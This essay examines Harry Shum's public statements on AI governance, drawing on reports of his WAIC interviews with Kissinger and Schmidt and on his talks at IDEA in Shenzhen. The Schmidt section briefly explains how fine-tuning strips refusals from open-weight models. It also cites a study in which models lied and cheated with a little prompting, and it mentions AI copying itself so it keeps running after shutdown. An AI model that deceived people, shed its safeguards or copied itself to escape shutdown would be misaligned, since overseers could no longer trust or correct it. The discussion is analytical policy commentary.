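Kissinger mainly argued that China and the United States must keep talking and that neither should try to dominate AI. *China, U.S. Should Avoid Trying to Monopolize Tech, Kissinger Says* (Walsh, 2021) reports him saying that safe development was possible only "if both sides agree on some limitations". He also wanted people to examine a technology's historical and strategic effects as well as its technical ones. In *Quotable quotes from WAIC 2021* (Shi, 2021), he speaks more generally, describing AI as the start of "a new world".

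This is the logic of nuclear arms control, which Kissinger helped to negotiate in the 1970s. Neither side will hold back alone, because it fears that the other will go ahead, so they must talk to reach an agreement. The comparison is weak on verification, because each side could count the other's missile silos from satellites, but it is much harder to check what software a rival is training in a data centre. The press accounts do not show whether Shum raised this problem.

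Kissinger's remarks on human dignity come from two later reports, China Daily's *In the AI age, what will shape the future* (2025) and a 2025 report in Huanqiu. According to both, he told Shum that human destiny and dignity must be central as the technology develops, and asked the world to balance excitement with vigilance. The two reports use almost the same words, so they are probably not independent, but the idea fits *Genesis*, the 2024 book on AI that Kissinger wrote with Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive.

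The interview is poor evidence of what Shum thinks, because the 2021 reports do not mention him and none of the coverage quotes his questions. Kissinger had also been making the same appeal elsewhere. Pearls and Irritations' *Henry Kissinger marks 50 years since first China visit* quotes him calling that week for "a serious dialogue" between the two governments.

### Schmidt in 2025

Shum interviewed Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, at the opening ceremony on 26 July 2025, the day Li Qiang proposed the new organisation. According to the organisers' press release (WAIC, 2025), two of his questions were how Schmidt saw the state of AI in China and how to balance openness with the spread of the technology. Openness was a natural topic for Schmidt, who ran Google when it made its Android phone software open source.

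Schmidt answered by discussing open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. He said many of the leading Chinese models were open-weight. Openness speeds up innovation because more people can take part, but it also makes misuse easier because users can remove a model's guardrails, the limits on what it may do. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but someone with the parameters can train it further on examples in which it complies, until it stops refusing. Further training for a harmless purpose can also weaken the refusals by accident. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can prevent such changes and block users who abuse it.

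Schmidt still opposed giving up openness and wanted countries to improve the protections together. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so an international agreement would have to work mainly before release, for example by requiring tests or keeping the most dangerous models closed. Keeping models closed would limit the openness he wanted to preserve.

Schmidt also said that China and the United States should discuss whether AI should be allowed to control weapons, copy itself or learn on its own. All three could take away people's chance to intervene. A weapon may fire before anyone can review the decision, a copy may keep running after someone shuts down the original, and a system that keeps learning may no longer behave as it did in testing. Schmidt wanted talks on how people could keep ultimate control, and did not think that simply halting development was the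 answer.

According to the organisers, he also saw the lack of enforceable safeguards as a fundamental flaw. He said the two countries already had some channels for talking, but nobody had a method for making AI follow rules completely. He cited an American study, unnamed in the reports, in which models still lied and cheated with a little prompting. *Google Ex-CEO Eric Schmidt Urges Global Cooperation on AI Rules* (Tang, 2025) reports that, ideally, developers would train AI so that it "never learns to do bad things".

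That could mean keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data, but much of the knowledge that helps people make poisons also helps them make medicines. It could also mean training the model to have good values, which is closer to how the organisers' release describes his idea. But someone else can train those values out of an open-weight model.

The conference took up the same themes a year later. *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), published in Jiemian, encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner" and calls for leading companies to give their models "necessary guardrails" and for AI to stay under human control. It does not explain how guardrails could remain in place once anyone can alter the model.

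### Which of these views are Shum's?

Reports differ on who made the best-known point of the 2025 conversation, that the key issue is who sets the boundaries of AI. China Daily and Huanqiu attribute it to "the conversation", which could mean either Shum or Schmidt. Their wording is so similar that one report is probably based on the other, or both on the same handout. The organisers attribute the point to Schmidt, and Tang also credits him with the call to set boundaries through international cooperation. It is therefore safest to credit Schmidt, not Shum.

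The only opinion from that day that a report attributes to Shum is much milder. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *How can China and the US shape the future of AI together* (2025), he stressed the importance of continued dialogue for mutual understanding. The item is very short and paraphrases him, but it agrees with what he said about international cooperation in 2020.

There is some evidence that Shum also expressed his views as host through his choice of guests and questions. Yicai's Chinese text says that he invited "old friends" to the opening conversations, which suggests that he had a say in who came. The opening conversations of 2021, 2023 and 2025 all dealt with cooperation, at a time when the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. In 2020 he assumed that a global system of governance was desirable and asked only how to build it.

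But cooperation is also a theme of the Chinese government. Li Qiang called for joint governance of AI at the same opening ceremony where Shum spoke to Schmidt. The organisers may have chosen the topic, and as host, Shum would have had little reason to voice any private disagreement there. None of his reported questions is about surveillance or censorship, although he knew both subjects from the 2019 dispute over Microsoft's Beijing laboratory. He may not have been interested in raising them, but courtesy or prudence at a state-backed event would explain the omission just as well.

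Shum probably believes in dialogue between China and the United States, since he has built his career in both countries and kept returning to the subject over five years with different guests. It is much less clear which rules he would support. In the published accounts of the dialogues, he does not say what limits AI should have, how governments should enforce them, or whether they should restrict open-weight models.

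## What has he said about governance in his own talks since leaving Microsoft?

Shum has said little about governance when speaking for himself. His clearest statement came in September 2024, when he told a Shanghai audience that the world needs new frameworks for governing AI, but he did not describe one. His talks have mostly covered new technology and the businesses that could grow out of it. His institute came closer to a practical proposal in November 2026, when it showed tools for making AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) safer to use.

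The record consists of press reports, official releases and, for some talks, only headlines, so he may have said more than this table shows.

| Talk | Risk named | Who should act | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaoice product launch, August 2020 | None reported | – | – |
| IDEA conference, Shenzhen, November 2022 | Insecure computing | Engineers, by implication | A security processor |
| AI governance forum, Hong Kong, December 2023 | Effects on society, unspecified | Nobody in particular | Principles and a framework |
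| Bund conference, Shanghai, September 2024 | AI's disruptive power | "We" | New governance frameworks |
| IDEA conference, Shenzhen, November 2025 | None in the headlines | – | – |
| IDEA conference, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Unchecked AI-written code, leaks of private data | Engineers | Verified code, secure hardware |

### More AI beings than people

In July 2020 Microsoft spun off Xiaoice, the chatbot Shum had promoted in his a16z talk, and he became chairman of the new company. Leiphone, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the plan was to make money from Xiaoice in China. That August, when the company launched the chatbot's eighth generation, Shum predicted that AI beings would one day outnumber humans. Leiphone's headline included the prediction and revenue of more than 100 million, presumably yuan.

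The headline includes no ethical conclusion, although the prediction suggests several. If most of the voices people encounter are artificial, people need to know when they are talking to a machine, and someone has to be responsible for what it tells them. Shum was chairman of a chatbot company, and the prediction also implied that its market would grow.

### Two calls for a framework

In December 2023 Shum gave a welcome speech at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. He spoke as council chairman of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), which held the forum with Tsinghua. About 400 people attended the first day, including officials from mainland China, Hong Kong and several other governments. In the extract HKUST published, he said that AI had advanced further than anyone could have imagined ten years earlier. He called it "equally crucial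 to consider the societal repercussions" and mentioned "the importance of establishing some guiding principles and framework".

He did not say what the repercussions were or who should write the principles. Sun Dong, Hong Kong's technology secretary, was more concrete, citing the city government's Ethical AI Framework, which offers guidance on running AI projects and managing their risks. But hosts rarely set out policy in a welcome speech, so we can infer little about Shum's views from his vagueness.

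Shum also co-chaired the forum's academic committee, and such committees usually help choose the speakers. The programme included Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who was to speak about managing the risks of the most advanced AI, and Brad Smith, who had written the 2018 foreword with Shum. Executives from Anthropic, xAI, Huawei and the Chinese company Baichuan AI were also due to speak. If Shum helped choose the speakers, he probably wanted American and Chinese developers to discuss governance at the same event.

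He was a little more specific on 5 September 2024, in a keynote at the opening of the Inclusion Conference on the Bund in Shanghai. Huanqiu reports that he urged people to take governance seriously and build responsible AI as the technology's disruptive power became visible. He wanted new frameworks that could handle conditions in different countries and regions, and asked what technical means people had to build a new system from a global perspective.

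These two aims can conflict, because a system that adapts to every country may have few common rules, while a strict global one would override national differences. One compromise is the approach used in aviation, where national regulators enforce shared minimum standards, but Shum did not say whether he had anything like that in mind. He also asked only about technical means, leaving out the harder political problem of getting governments to accept limits on themselves.

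About a sixth of Huanqiu's report covers governance, and the rest covers how people interact with computers and how businesses can use large models. Shum returned to his 2018 point about extending human abilities, now calling it "intelligence augmentation", and recommended a book on the subject by the journalist John Markoff. He also said that no miraculous model would suddenly take over every workflow, because agents need a long time to adjust to engineering and the market. This is reassuring about the speed of change, but it leaves open what happens to workers once the adjustment is complete.

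### The speeches at his own institute

Shum gives his longest talks at the annual conference of the International Digital Economy Academy (IDEA), the Shenzhen institute he founded. The conference began in 2021, and the institute's 2025 handbook describes it as a launch event for the results of research, industry and investment. In 2025 the organisers scheduled his keynote and the institute's new products in the same two-hour slot. The afternoon had six forums, on subjects ranging from technology applications to entrepreneurship.

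An earlier edition of the handbook lists what the institute presented from 2021 to 2024, including AI models for finance, vision and marketing, and several white papers on the "low-altitude economy", the Chinese term for commercial use of drones and other low-flying aircraft. Shum speaks at these events as head of an organisation that develops AI and helps found companies, which gives him good access to the technology but also a reason to prefer problems that a new product can solve.

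In November 2025 he spoke about five dimensions of the evolution of intelligence. According to Leiphone's headlines, he saw opportunities beyond the technology itself, and the speech ranged from new models to the low-altitude era. Governance could be one of the five dimensions, which the headlines don't list, but their emphasis is on technology and opportunity.

The speech on 24 November 2026 lasted nearly three hours. According to 智东西's *欢迎黄仁勋归来！沈向洋近3小时硬核演讲，灵巧手是人类在AI面前最后的尊严* (2026), Shum said that AI had shaken up mathematics, programming and video over the past year. OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy's observation that people live in separate AI worlds struck him even more. About a billion people have used large models and about 20 million have used them for work such as mathematics and programming, but perhaps only 5,000 have access to the most advanced ones. Shum said that he and his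 audience might not be among them. QbitAI (2026), in *沈向洋刚讲了好多AI非共识啊*, instead describes the 5,000 as the people who really understand how powerful the most advanced AI is.

Either version poses a serious problem for governance. Legislators cannot write sensible rules for systems whose abilities they have not seen, and they would depend on the developers to describe those abilities. Independent testing before release would be one remedy. In both reports, however, Shum went on from Karpathy's observation to discuss opportunities for computer scientists, under the slogan "Rethink Computer Science".

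### Checking code that nobody reads

One of those opportunities is MoonBit, a programming language for AI agents that a team at IDEA led by Zhang Hongbo has developed since 2022. As agents write more code, people find it harder to check every line. MoonBit addresses this with a sandbox, which limits the files and other resources that the generated code can reach, and formal verification, which lets a developer prove that the code does what it should.

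In formal verification, the developer first states the conditions a program must meet. For a program that transfers money from account A to account B, they might be:

before: 0 < amount ≤ balance of A

after: balance of A + balance of B is unchanged

The AI writes the program and helps write a proof that the second condition holds whenever the first one does. A separate tool then checks the proof. A valid proof covers every permitted amount, including those that no one thought to test. The compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the machine, could still introduce a mistake, so the team also verifies the translated code.

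This partly avoids the black box problem from Shum's Tsinghua lecture. Nobody needs to know why the model wrote a line of code if a reliable tool can prove that the finished program meets its conditions. But the proof covers only the conditions the developer wrote down. The program above could pass while sending money to the wrong person, because neither condition covers who owns account B. The method also doesn't help much with decisions such as a medical diagnosis, since nobody can write a complete formal definition of a correct one.

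The team's published results are mostly about cost and speed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a database engine in MoonBit and in Rust, an established language, and the two versions passed almost the same share of about 500 tests. The MoonBit version used 12 percent fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes. Neither report includes results from attempts to break out of the sandbox. According to QbitAI, Shum hoped a Chinese team would create the language of the agent era and that it would have global influence, which is more an industrial goal than a safety one.

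### Keeping passwords away from the cloud

The institute also showed a prototype device that protects users' data from the online services an AI agent uses. 智东西 gives the example of an agent applying for jobs. It reads and edits a CV, searches for vacancies and submits forms through a browser, so the user's phone number, identity number and work history may pass through several companies' systems.

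Before sending anything to a large model in the cloud, the device removes sensitive details the task does not require. It also operates the browser and other tools itself, so important passwords never leave the user's equipment. A small model on the device determines what to filter and when to call the larger one. The prototype mainly uses three chips, and its parts cost less than 1,000 yuan.

In 2022 Shum proposed a "secure processing unit" to protect data while a computer is working on it. The new prototype extends this to the harness, the software that plans an agent's tasks, runs its tools and checks the results. Wang Jiaping, who leads the institute's security centre, said that the more users trust an agent, the more data and permissions they will give it, and the more it can do.

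That makes privacy a condition for selling agents as well as a benefit to users. The device should reduce leaks if its filter works well, but a small model may miss an identifying detail or remove one that a doctor needs. It does less to prevent the agent's own mistakes, such as keeping a password secret but using it to send the wrong file or buy the wrong thing.

### Rules for drones

The most detailed rules in the 2026 speech were for aircraft. Shum said his team was planning for around ten million flights a day in a city like Shenzhen, with 100,000 to a million aircraft in the air at once. At that scale, he said, different operators must share the same airspace, so it is not enough for each aircraft to fly safely.

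The institute's sixth white paper on the subject describes a system that combines physical limits with operating rules. It checks whether an aircraft can follow its planned route and whether it has permission to be in that airspace at that time. At a test site in Shenzhen, each drone reports its position every second, and a control centre can order it to avoid a collision. The operators can also simulate bad weather or a lost connection in advance.

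The drone plan is much more complete than anything Shum has proposed for AI in general. It specifies what to monitor, how to grant permission and who can intervene. Drones are easier to govern because their position can be measured and a collision is plainly a failure, whereas people disagree about which chatbot answers are harmful. Still, the plan shows that his institute can work out detailed operating rules when its own technology depends on them.

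### Loss of control, misuse and jobs

About a tenth of 智东西's account of the 2026 speech covers security tools, and the account does not mention regulation of AI models. Technology and business probably make up more than nine-tenths of the reported talks, though this is a rough estimate because technology reporters may leave out general remarks about ethics.

None of the reports shows Shum discussing the deliberate misuse of AI or the possibility that people could lose control of it. He had addressed loss of control at a Microsoft conference in 2015. According to a Chinese translation of that talk, he called the fear of an uncontrollable superintelligence an extreme view and described AI as a complement to human abilities. AI has advanced greatly since then, and in 2026 he spoke of systems that had solved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The reports do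 not show whether he had reconsidered the danger.

Speakers at the 2026 conference discussed jobs mainly as a guide to where robots would sell. Yao Song, an entrepreneur, suggested looking for places with too few workers or high wages, dangerous or unhealthy work, and technology reliable enough to use. Shum focused on why robots still struggle to fold a quilt. He blamed a lack of training data and the difficulty of building a good robotic hand, which he called humanity's last dignity in the face of AI. He hoped Shenzhen would be the first to develop a mature supply chain for robots.
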